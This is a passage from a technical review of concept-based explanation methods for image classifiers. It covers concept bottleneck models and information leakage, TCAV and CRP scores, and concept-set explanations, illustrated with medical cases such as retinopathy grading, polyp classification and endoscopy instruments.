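Intervening with the true concept values can also increase the error, as it did slightly in a joint CBM with $\lambda$ = 0.01. This suggests that the label predictor was relying on the predicted values for information other than the concepts.

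### Diabetic retinopathy, explained both ways

In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) compared TCAV with CBMs on the eye disease that Kim and colleagues had studied. They used TCAV to explain an ordinary classifier, and trained sequential CBMs on either all six signs that doctors use to grade the disease or the four most common.

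Only one collection, of 1,842 images, had both grades and annotations for all six signs. The ordinary classifier needed only grades, so it could learn from more than 33,800 images. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the five grades.

| Classifier | Test images from four collections | Test images from the annotated collection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.3% | 55.2% |
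| CBM, four signs | 44.8% | 51.7% |
| CBM, six signs | 39.9% | 56.0% |

The six-sign CBM did well on this measure for images like those it had trained on, but it graded fewer of them correctly overall (55.0% against 66.7%). It did badly on the wider set. Most of the loss in performance probably comes from the shortage of annotated images, not from the bottleneck itself.

The TCAV scores mostly matched the grading guidelines. One exception was IRMA, a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors associate mainly with level 3 but which had the highest score at level 2. Some of the level 2 images contained IRMA, and the classifier had graded several level 3 images as level 2. TCAV could suggest a reason for these errors but not correct them. Storås and Sundgaard could correct individual cases with the CBM. It graded one level 4 image as level 3 because it had missed the growth of new blood vessels,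 and marking that sign as present corrected the grade.

Correcting the wrong concepts in misclassified images raised the CBM's balanced accuracy from 56.0% to 69.4%. A doctor could not expect so large a gain, because they would not know in advance which grades were wrong, and correcting concepts in the other images could make right grades wrong. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected concepts in every test image, balanced accuracy reached only 59.0%, and overall accuracy fell slightly, to 54.0%. They conclude that TCAV offers the better trade-off until larger annotated datasets exist.

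### Concept labels from a vision-language model

Many later CBMs avoid hand labels by using a vision-language model such as CLIP. A vision-language model learns from captioned images to turn pictures and phrases into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that the vectors for a picture and a phrase that fits it point in similar directions. The similarity between the two vectors can then replace a human's concept label. In some versions, a language model also writes the list of concepts.

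Ji and colleagues built their polyp classifier this way. They took its 62 concepts from three clinical classification systems and wrote each as a phrase, such as "a colonoscopy image showing pale whitish mucosal surface". They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million biomedical images and captions, to compare each phrase with overlapping patches of an image, and took the highest similarity as the target value for that concept. They trained the whole CBM jointly, with a weighted sum as its label predictor.

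The CBM's macro F1 score (the average F1 over the three classes) was 95.20%, compared with 94.97% for an ordinary network, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.835). That is encouraging, but the study had only 508 images from one hospital, and images of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. The images of serrated lesions also had a lower resolution than those of the other two classes. Resizing made all the images the same size, but traces of the original resolution might still have helped both networks recognize the serrated lesions.

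Replacing BiomedCLIP with the general-purpose CLIP barely changed the classifier's accuracy (93.78% against 93.80% in a matched comparison). This suggests that accuracy does not depend much on how well the targets capture the medical meaning of the phrases.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes two broader limits. The concepts must be easy to put into words, and the vision-language model must interpret them correctly, which is difficult in a specialised field. CBMs of this kind also still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which implies that their concept lists leave out something useful.

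### What else a concept value can carry

The main objection to CBMs is leakage, where a concept value carries information about the label that has nothing to do with the concept. A true concept label might be "yes" or "no", but the predicted value can be 0.91 or 0.97, and the label predictor can learn to treat those differently.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this on the knee x-rays by training CBMs with only one concept each. They also predicted severity from the radiologists' value for the same concept, which should be the best a one-concept model can do. The joint CBMs did better for all ten concepts, so their single number evidently encoded much more than the concept. For one concept, the typical error was 0.44 for the joint CBM and 0.80 for the radiologists' value.

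They recommended training the two parts separately, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concept network never sees the label. They trained a CBM to say whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept values were then always "no", so the CBM should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The concept values reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which revealed something about which digit it was.

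In another experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts and the CBM had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two scored 0.875 on AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The jointly trained CBM scored 0.999, so its two concept values must also have contained information about the third.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) explains why this matters to doctors. Suppose a CBM recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode clues about spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase those clues, and the recommendation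 could change for no medical reason. The contribution shown next to "tumour grade" would also be misleading, because it would include the effect of those clues.

They measure leakage with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $\hat C$ is the predicted concept value, $C$ the true one and $Y$ the label, the concept leaks when

$$I(\hat C; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

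A second score measures how much extra information the predicted concepts carry about each other. Across models, these scores were good predictors of differences in performance after interventions.

### Stopping the leak, or using it

The simplest remedy is to round every concept value to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no connection to the labels, and accuracy dropped to about 50%, as it should. But rounding doesn't always work. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about an image.

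Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a concept value for containing the concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty:

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t_j\big)^2$$

$z_j$ is the activation for concept $j$, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pushes the activation towards the same value for every image with the concept, and random noise added to the activations obscures the remaining differences.

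To test it, they left some image properties off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about those properties the activations removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table compares an ordinary CBM with the strictest Minimal CBM.

| Images | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, Minimal CBM | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
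| Small everyday photos | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the robot-arm images, the penalty eliminated the leakage but also most of the accuracy, because the listed concepts contain little information about the object's shape, which was the label. Almudévar and colleagues see this drop as a sign that the model has stopped relying on hidden information. On the everyday photos, the penalty removed very little of the leakage, so the problem is far from solved for realistic images.

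Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite lesson from such results. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a CBM that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be worth using. In this view, leakage is benign if the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that changes during an intervention. To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the label error when all the predicted concepts are replaced with their true values.

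In one test on the bird photos with only 22 concepts, a CBM without leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A CBM with 500 extra unlabelled channels and the new training term was right 73.3% of the time. It also predicted the concepts about as well and improved more with interventions. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the CBM without leakage.

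This is a good argument for a more useful classifier but a less convincing defence of the explanation. The 26 extra points of accuracy must come largely from channels with no names. Overlap among the five largest weights doesn't rule that out, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a CBM without leakage could offer no more. That seems fair if the model also outputs how much the unnamed channels contributed.

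Recent studies have mostly improved the tests for leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy beyond the best that the true concepts allow, and tries to reduce it by restricting which concepts can influence each other and the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the scores of Parisini and colleagues to four designs. The model with the lowest leakage, close to zero, predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the label.

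*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining each model with the concept labels shuffled between images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on each other, showed no sign of leakage. A well-known CBM that gets its concepts from a vision-language model leaked strongly, because its label predictor could recover the class from continuous concept values.

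### Many signs, or the same sign many times

The polyp classifier of Ji and colleagues also combines continuous values with concepts from a vision-language model. To see how the classifier used the 62 concepts, they set each one to zero in turn and measured the change in F1, which ranged from −0.80 to +0.40 percentage points. They took this to mean that the classifier draws on many signs, much as an endoscopist weighs several features of a polyp.

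The same result could mean that the concepts are redundant. The list includes both "spontaneous bleeding from the lesion" and "friable tissue that bleeds on contact". Suppose each adds 3 to a "malignant" logit that has to exceed 2. Removing either one leaves 3, so the decision stands. The same would happen with two unrelated concepts, such as bleeding and a destroyed surface pattern. Removing one concept at a time therefore can't distinguish the two readings.

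Other details make redundancy at least as plausible. Ji and colleagues wrote each concept with one of the three classes in mind, so the 24 concepts for serrated lesions could all act as versions of "looks like a serrated lesion". A choice between three classes depends on only two numbers, the differences between the logits, so many of the 62 concepts could repeat the same information. The same network trained without any concept targets did nearly as well, with an F1 of 92.90%, even though its 62 channels had no assigned meaning. High accuracy is therefore little evidence that the named concepts are responsible for the classifier's performance.

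The changes are also small enough to be mostly noise. A drop of 0.80 points corresponds to roughly four of the 508 images, and its standard deviation across the five test runs was 0.75. The experiment also used a model with weaker concept training ($\lambda$ = 0.1) than the main one ($\lambda$ = 1.0), so it is a poor guide to how the main model uses its concepts.

Both readings may be partly true, since real signs of cancer tend to occur together. A better test would remove whole groups of similar concepts, or keep only a few and retrain the last layer. If the classifier performed as well with five concepts as with 62, most of the list would be redundant.

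### Learned concepts with exact contributions

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also computes the decision from concepts, but the network learns them without human labels. The concepts therefore have no prescribed meaning, so leakage in the usual sense, where a concept's value carries information beyond that meaning, doesn't arise. However, someone has to work out what each concept represents.

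FaCT places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passes only its reconstruction of the activations to the later layers, so the prediction depends entirely on the autoencoder's features. Stevens and colleagues, by contrast, added back the part of the activations that their autoencoder's features had missed.

The rest of the classifier is a B-cos network. Each of its layers multiplies the input by weights and scales each result according to how closely the input's direction matches those weights. The layers have no added constants. For any one image, the whole network therefore reduces to a single set of weights, and the logit for class $c$ is exactly

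$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{i,j} \tilde W^{c}_{ijk}\, U_{ijk} \Big)$$

where $U_{ijk}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $i,j$, and $\tilde W^{c}_{ijk}$ is its weight for this image. The part in brackets is the concept's contribution. If "wheel" has activations of 3 and 1 at two positions, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, it contributes 1.7. In one photo of a school bus, a concept for yellow accounted for 4.3% of the logit. The same arithmetic divides each concept's activation exactly among the pixels.

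CRP also divides up a logit, but its result depends on the choice of rules. In FaCT, the weights come directly from the network's computation. But they change with the image, so removing a concept that contributes 1.7 won't necessarily lower the logit by 1.7. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, the logit fell faster than with rankings based on gradients or Sobol indices. In an early layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed just a few concepts. Those concepts contributed to every decision, so a contribution can be exact and still explain little about a particular image.

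FaCT can't explain an existing classifier, because it needs a B-cos network. Adding the concept layer lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than three percentage points.

The researchers also asked 38 volunteers to rate the interpretability of 200 randomly chosen FaCT concepts and 60 ordinary channels of a B-cos network on a five-point scale, using the ten images that most activated each one. The volunteers rated the FaCT concepts much higher. Each group of volunteers saw some FaCT concepts with maps of the pixels that activated them and others without. The maps raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. However, the published comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without maps, so part of that gain may be regression to the mean, since concepts selected for low scores tend to score higher when rated again, even without maps.

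The volunteers only judged whether a concept seemed clear, and nobody checked whether they had understood it correctly. In the experiment with black borders, people rated CRP's explanations the least clear but learned the most from them. Software also can't yet name the concepts reliably. When the researchers used it to match FaCT's concepts to common English words, it suggested "balls" and "jerseys" for two concepts in a basketball photo, but its best match for the players' limbs was "flexible".

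## What a concept score measures

In many classifiers, a concept's share of the output can differ from the effect of deleting the concept, as it does in FaCT, and the output's sensitivity to the concept can differ from both. Papers don't always distinguish these quantities. Storås and colleagues, for instance, use the word "importance" for both TCAV scores and CRP relevance, although the two methods gave conflicting results for the same endoscopy classifier.

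### Two small examples

Suppose a logit equals 3a + 0.5b, where a and b are the amounts of two concepts in an image. In one image a is 0.1 and b is 4, so the logit is 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3. The logit is six times as sensitive to a as to b (3 against 0.5), but b contributes more to it in this image (2.0 against 0.3). TCAV gives both concepts the same score, 1, because more of either raises the logit in every image.

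Setting b to zero lowers the logit by 2.0, and setting a to zero lowers it by 0.3. Deletion and contribution agree here because the logit is a plain sum and both measures compare the image with one that has none of the concept. A different baseline would change the result. If b is about 4 in most images, for example, it may make more sense to replace it with 4 than with 0, which leaves the logit unchanged.

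In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) calculate a concept's contribution relative to an explicit baseline. They take the difference between the concept's presence in an image patch and its presence in an artificial baseline where the model is uncertain, then multiply it by a fixed coefficient that links the concept to the class. If b's presence in the baseline were 3, its contribution would be 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5.

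In the second example the output is min(a + b, 1), so it rises with a and b but never goes above 1. A disease score might behave like this if one clear sign were enough to maximize it. When a and b are both 1, their sum is 2, so a small change in either concept leaves the output at 1 and both gradients are zero. Deleting either concept also leaves the output at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0.

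Shapley values give each concept 0.5, because the concept added first raises the output from 0 to 1, the second adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the orderings. Integrated gradients also gives each concept 0.5, because as a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the output changes only during the first half of the way.

| Measure | a in 3a + 0.5b | b in 3a + 0.5b | a in min(a + b, 1) | b in min(a + b, 1) |
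|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop when deleted alone | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) used an example of this kind to show that gradients can miss inputs that matter. LRP, the method behind CRP, can miss them too. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that in a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule sets each unit's relevance to its activation times its gradient, so a unit with zero gradient gets zero relevance. This product is also a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the unit were set to zero.

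All of these numbers are correct, and which one to report depends on the question. The deletion effect is the right one if a doctor asks whether the diagnosis would have been the same without the bleeding. If she asks which signs the diagnosis was based on, a Shapley value is more useful, because deletion effects can suggest the absurd answer "none".

The choice of method matters less near the end of the network. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) shows that activation times gradient, integrated gradients and two methods based on hiding concepts are all optimal at the last layer before the logits. Plain sensitivity is not one of them, and the first example shows how it can rank concepts differently even in a simple sum.

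### Where a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1

Many image classifiers end by averaging each channel and taking a weighted sum of the averages, and TCAV behaves oddly just before this point. The logit for class $c$ is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $i,j$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ and $b^c$ are the learned weights and constant. Its gradient with respect to any activation is

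$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The gradient does not depend on the activations, so it is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity for a given CAV. The TCAV score is 1 if that sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise.

For example, if the weights of two channels for a class are 1 and −1.3, and we ignore the constant factor $1/Z$, a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) gives a sensitivity of 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02, so the TCAV score is 1. A slightly different CAV, (0.78, 0.63), gives 0.78 − 0.82 = −0.04, so the score is 0.

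*E-TCAV* proves this for any layer followed only by a weighted sum, and notes that ResNet, Inception and DenseNet all have such a layer. Rahman and colleagues saw the effect in their melanoma classifiers, where every TCAV run at the last layer of their convolutional networks gave exactly 0 or 1. When they used the TCAV code in Captum, a software library, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1.

Averaging over runs hides the problem. If 14 of 20 runs give 1 and the rest give 0, the mean of 0.7 reflects only how often the CAV landed on the positive side. The images had no influence on the score, but a user could take it to mean that 70% of them respond to the concept. A t-test against 0.5 would give a p-value of about 0.07, so the user would call the concept insignificant. Schnoor and colleagues describe such averages as underconfident, because the noise in each CAV pulls them towards 0.5.

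*E-TCAV* uses this effect to speed up scoring. If the score depends only on the weights and the CAV, the software can compute it without the class's images, and the paper suggests using this quick score in place of scores from the last few layers. It measures agreement between layers as 1 minus the average difference between their scores. Agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 for up to four layers back, which still allows an average difference of almost 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measuring how many images respond to a concept requires an earlier layer. At the last layer, reporting the sensitivity itself would be more informative, because it has a magnitude.

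### Instruments in the endoscopy images

Storås and colleagues compared TCAV with CRP on the ResNet152 that sorts frames from the digestive tract into "normal" and "abnormal". They studied two concepts, polyps and instruments, and expected instruments to matter less because they appear in both kinds of frame.

The TCAV test used 20 pairs of example sets per concept, with 45 images in each set. To keep the two concepts separate, the test included instruments in 20 of the images in both the positive and the negative sets for "polyp", and polyps in 20 of the images in both sets for "instrument". Only "polyp" was significant. Its score was 1 for "abnormal" in all 20 pairs and 0 for "normal".

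They say this is expected because all the abnormal test images contained polyps and none of the normal ones did. But they applied TCAV to the last convolutional layer, where the score doesn't depend on the test images and would have been 1 for any images. The result does show that the network's "polyp" direction reliably raises the "abnormal" logit, which is reassuring, but not how strongly.

The concept "instrument" was insignificant for both classes. With CRP, however, the instrument channel had positive relevance for "normal" in normal frames, as if an instrument were a sign of health. Storås and colleagues suspected a spurious correlation and tested it by cutting insertion tubes (the long, flexible part of an endoscope) out of some images and pasting them into images without instruments. Accuracy fell from 0.943 to 0.783 on abnormal images and rose from 0.949 to 0.967 on normal images.

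The training data probably explain this. The "normal" class included retroflex views, in which the doctor bends the tip of the endoscope back so that the camera points along the endoscope's own tube. A network could easily learn to associate a visible tube with "normal". A separate analysis with PCX, which groups similar explanations, also found that the network used the tube to recognise some normal images.

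#### Why the two methods disagreed

Storås and colleagues used the CAVs to choose channels for CRP, so the two methods they compared were not independent. They examined the heatmaps of the 9 to 12 channels with the largest average weights in the CAVs, and chose channel 1063 as "instrument" for normal images and channel 682 for abnormal ones. Using a different channel for each class makes the relevance values hard to compare, because some of the difference could come from the choice of channel.

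At this layer, both methods also use the same class weights. Under LRP's basic rule, a channel's relevance is its average activation times its weight. The activations can't be negative, so the relevance has the same sign as the weight. TCAV multiplies each of the 2,048 channel weights by the matching entry of the CAV, adds the products and keeps only the sign of the total. In the example with weights of 1 and −1.3, an average activation of 5 in the first channel would give that channel a relevance of 5, even though the CAV total is so close to zero that its sign changes from run to run.

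Something similar may have happened with instruments. Storås and colleagues found that instruments marked with the number 20 were associated with "abnormal", while insertion tubes were associated with "normal". A single CAV for all instruments could mix the two and have no consistent effect.

Another possible cause they mention is that linear classifiers can give a skewed estimate of a concept's direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues explain that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose an instrument adds (1, 0) to two channels and bright light adds (1, 1). A good detector has to ignore the light, so it subtracts the second channel from the first, which makes its direction (1, −1). If the class weights are 1 and 2, adding an instrument raises the logit by 1, but a step along the detector's direction changes it by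 1 − 2 = −1, so TCAV would get the sign wrong.

The paper's discussion first contrasts the two methods on instruments and the "normal" class, but then says that they disagree only on instruments and the "abnormal" class. The reported relevance values fit the first statement. The discrepancy makes little difference to the predictions, because with two classes they depend only on the gap between the logits, so anything that favours "normal" works against "abnormal".

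#### What the pasting test can show

The pasting test changes the image and measures the result, so it is better evidence about the classifier's behaviour than either score. It supports the conclusion drawn from CRP that insertion tubes push predictions towards "normal". It can't confirm the size of any relevance value, or that channel 1063 is responsible. The researchers would have to switch the channel off to test whether it is responsible.

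The change in accuracy could also come from what the pasted tube covers. The tube might hide a polyp, which would make an abnormal image look normal even to a classifier that ignored instruments. It might also hide a harmless spot that the classifier had mistaken for disease, which would raise accuracy on normal images. Supplement B gives the details of the pasting, but the main text includes no comparison with a neutral object of the same size. The test also does not measure how much instruments matter in unedited images.

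CRP was still more useful as a warning here, because a developer who relied on TCAV would probably have stopped worrying about instruments. But one concept in one network is not enough to show that CRP is generally better at finding shortcuts.

### Common misreadings

Several concepts can all have a TCAV score of 1, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a concept accounts for 80% of the decision. At the last layer, it means that 80% of the CAVs had a positive effect, not that 80% of the images respond to the concept.

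People also mistake a consistent sign for a strong effect. Even Wenkmann and Garreau, who study the statistics of TCAV, describe a low score as "a strong negative effect", when it only shows that the effect is usually negative. The melanoma classifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on shuffled labels shows how misleading this can be. Its largest TCAV effect was nearly as big as those of the real classifiers, but its logits barely varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the real ones.

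A concept can fail the t-test for significance even if the classifier uses it. This can happen because the CAV is unstable, as may have happened with instruments, or because the concept strongly raises the logit in half of the images and strongly lowers it in the other half.

Finally, a concept's relevance to a classifier is not evidence that it causes a disease. The CRP result does not show that endoscopes keep the bowel healthy, and this kind of mistake is easier to make when the concept is a medical sign. Rahman and colleagues found that their melanoma classifiers responded strongly to edits that added irregular pigmentation. The checklist that dermatologists use treats this as a minor sign and unusual blood vessels as a major one. The difference might reflect a flaw in the classifiers or the edited images, so it does not justify changing the checklist. The researchers present it as a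 question for doctors to investigate.

### Sets of concepts in place of scores

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for two kinds of concept set instead of scoring concepts one at a time. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if it no longer works when any concept is dropped from it, though a different set might have fewer concepts.

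Together, abductive and contrastive explanations describe the redundancy in the second example above, which single deletions miss. Suppose a classifier predicts "disease" whenever min(a + b, 1) is above 0.5. With a and b both at 1, either concept is enough to keep the prediction, so {a} and {b} are both abductive explanations. The only contrastive explanation is {a, b}, because both concepts must be removed to change the prediction.

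To apply the idea to real networks, Canizales and colleagues find a direction for each concept by averaging CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention it. They use linear maps to translate between CLIP's vectors and the classifier's activations. They then erase concepts in one of three ways. Their own method makes the smallest change to the vector that brings the chosen concepts to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

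Strictly, a set of concepts is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased, and with 300 concepts there are far too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. They then need to check only the case where all the other concepts are erased.

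That assumption can fail when some concepts count against the class. Suppose a polyp adds 2 to an "abnormal" score, bleeding adds 2, healthy lining subtracts 3, and the classifier predicts "abnormal" for any score above zero. The whole image scores 1. The polyp alone scores 2, so it passes the quick check. But the polyp and healthy lining together score −1, so the polyp is not sufficient. Canizales and colleagues report empirical support for the assumption in their models, but it would need to be tested again for a medical classifier.

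The paper tests the method on three types of network with everyday photos and satellite images. In some photos of ships, "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction. The number of sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction can be overwhelming. For correctly classified cars, one version of the search found an average of 548 such sets per image. If any two of 30 related concepts were enough, there would already be 435 sets. However, a few sets applied to many images. In each of the four groups of predictions that the paper analyses most closely, the best erasure method needed no more than five sets to cover every image.

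Some of the common sets made no sense. "Fairy" and "coal", for example, were each among the top explanations for satellite images of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues treat implausible sets as a sign of spurious reasoning in the model, but it seems more likely that the direction for "fairy" picks up something else in the activations. One of the three erasure methods is another source of doubt, because it often changed a VGG19 network's predictions before it had erased anything.

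Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, offer a stricter guarantee for a simpler kind of concept. They treat each channel before the final weighted sum as a concept, whether or not people can name it, and require every activation to lie between 0 and 1. They fix the activations in a set $S$ at their actual values and let the others take the worst possible ones. The smallest possible lead of the predicted class over a rival is then

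$$\Gamma(S) = \delta + \sum_{q \in S} x_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q)$$

where $x_q$ is the activation of channel $q$, $\Delta_q$ is its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two constants. If the lead is above zero for every rival, the set guarantees the prediction.

Suppose a network predicts "cat" over "dog", and $\delta$ is zero.

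| Channel | Activation | Weight for "cat" minus weight for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.9 | 3 |
| Whiskers | 0.8 | 2 |
| Collar | 0.5 | −1 |

If we fix only the ears, the worst case has no whiskers and a collar at full strength. The lead is then 2.7 + 0 − 1 = 1.7, so the ears are sufficient. Fixing only the whiskers gives a lead of 1.6 + 0 − 1 = 0.6, so they are sufficient too. The search starts with all the channels and removes one at a time while the guarantee holds. It ends with the ears if it tries to remove the whiskers first, and with the whiskers if it tries to remove the ears first. Hoarau and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the order. A user who sees only one of these sets could easily conclude that the other channel didn't matter.

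Another problem is that ReLU activations have no upper limit, so a channel that favours a rival class could in theory outweigh any set that leaves it free. Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating a realistic range from sample images, but this replaces the guarantee with a statistical one.

Contrastive sets show more directly than scores what would have to change for the classifier to make a different prediction. They are less useful for showing how much a concept affects the prediction. If removing a concept cuts the probability of disease from 99% to 55%, the prediction stays the same, so that concept alone does not form a contrastive set, although a doctor would probably want to know about it.

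### Choosing which number to report

Contribution and sensitivity measure different things, so no experiment can show that contribution is better in general. Researchers can still test whether a score correctly measures what it is meant to measure. The obvious way to test a claim about what the classifier would do if a concept changed is to change the concept in the image and measure the output.

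Rahman and colleagues came close to this with their melanoma classifiers, and their results show how hard it is. They first fitted a linear model that predicted the classifiers' logits on real images from another network's estimates of seven skin features. Blood vessels had the largest coefficient for all six classifiers trained on their main dataset. They then generated images in which they increased one feature at a time. Increasing pigmentation raised the logit by an average of 2.77, while increasing blood vessels raised it by only 0.29.

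Much of this conflict came from the edits, which changed more than one feature. Edits that increased blood vessels also weakened other features that raise the logit. When the researchers separated these effects, the change in blood vessels added between 0.40 and 1.25 to the logit. They could not explain a similar conflict over regression, a sign that part of a lesion has faded. The two methods disagreed about whether regression counted for or against melanoma.

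Classifiers are another good test when we really know which concept they respond to. Rahman and colleagues' first attempt did not meet this condition. They trained a classifier to detect a bluish-white veil over the lesion, but the images labelled high and low for the veil differed by 1.22 standard deviations in blood vessels and only 0.33 in the veil. Their editing method failed the test because it indicated that the classifier responded mostly to blood vessels and pigmentation. TCAV passed because its example images came from the same flawed labels. The researchers then matched the images on the other features.

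Scores also need to be compared with those from classifiers that have learned nothing. In the first classifier trained on shuffled labels, the largest editing effect, measured in logits, was 2.3% of the typical effect in the real classifiers. When the researchers divided each effect by the spread of its classifier's logits, the figure rose to 47%. They then trained 17 more such classifiers. On the adjusted scale, the average effect of pigmentation in the six real classifiers was 1.01, just above the 95th percentile for those trained on shuffled labels (0.88). The pigmentation result is therefore fairly convincing, but much less dramatic than it appears in raw logits.

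A few more experiments would probably show whether insertion tubes themselves push the endoscopy classifier's predictions towards "normal". The researchers could paste tubes only where they cover no polyp, and paste a neutral object of the same size in the same places. They could also switch off channel 1063 to see whether the effect of the tubes disappears, and compute a separate sensitivity for each type of instrument. If the tubes still shifted predictions towards "normal" and the neutral objects did not, the researchers should report the size of that shift to a developer.

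## Whether the model's concept is the one its name suggests

A score for "polyp" is useful to a doctor only if the direction or channel behind it stands for polyps. Suppose it stands for wet, shiny bumps instead. Most polyps would raise the score, but so would bubbles, and the label would mislead people even if the score was calculated correctly.

In post-hoc methods, nothing inside the network guarantees that a concept's name is correct. TCAV users name a direction after the example images they collected, and CRP users name a channel after looking at pictures it responds to.

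### One concept, two photo collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much a CAV depends on the source of its example images. For a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, they made two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two public photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal.

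The two CAVs for a concept nevertheless pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". In a layer with 512 channels, like this one, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so the two "rock" CAVs were no more alike than two random directions.

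One likely reason is that the collections show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photos tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared CAVs, not TCAV scores, so the result doesn't show how many scores would change. But they also tried a simpler method, which predicts the network's answers from the objects labelled in each photo, and its explanations changed a lot between datasets. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

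The researchers recommend example images that resemble the network's training data. For the endoscopy classifier, that would mean frames from similar equipment and patients. But such frames also repeat any coincidences in the training data, such as instruments that tend to appear next to polyps.

Someone could also exploit this dependence. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2022) showed that subtle changes to the example images can make an important concept look irrelevant, or an irrelevant one look important. An auditor should therefore not rely on example images supplied by the company that built the classifier.

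### Concepts that occur together

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to CAVs when concepts are correlated. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first version, colour and shape were independent. In the second, every red shape was a triangle, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

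The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a slight positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept, so a user could have swapped their names without noticing. The CAV for "red" also pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so it meant something like "red, and not blue or green".

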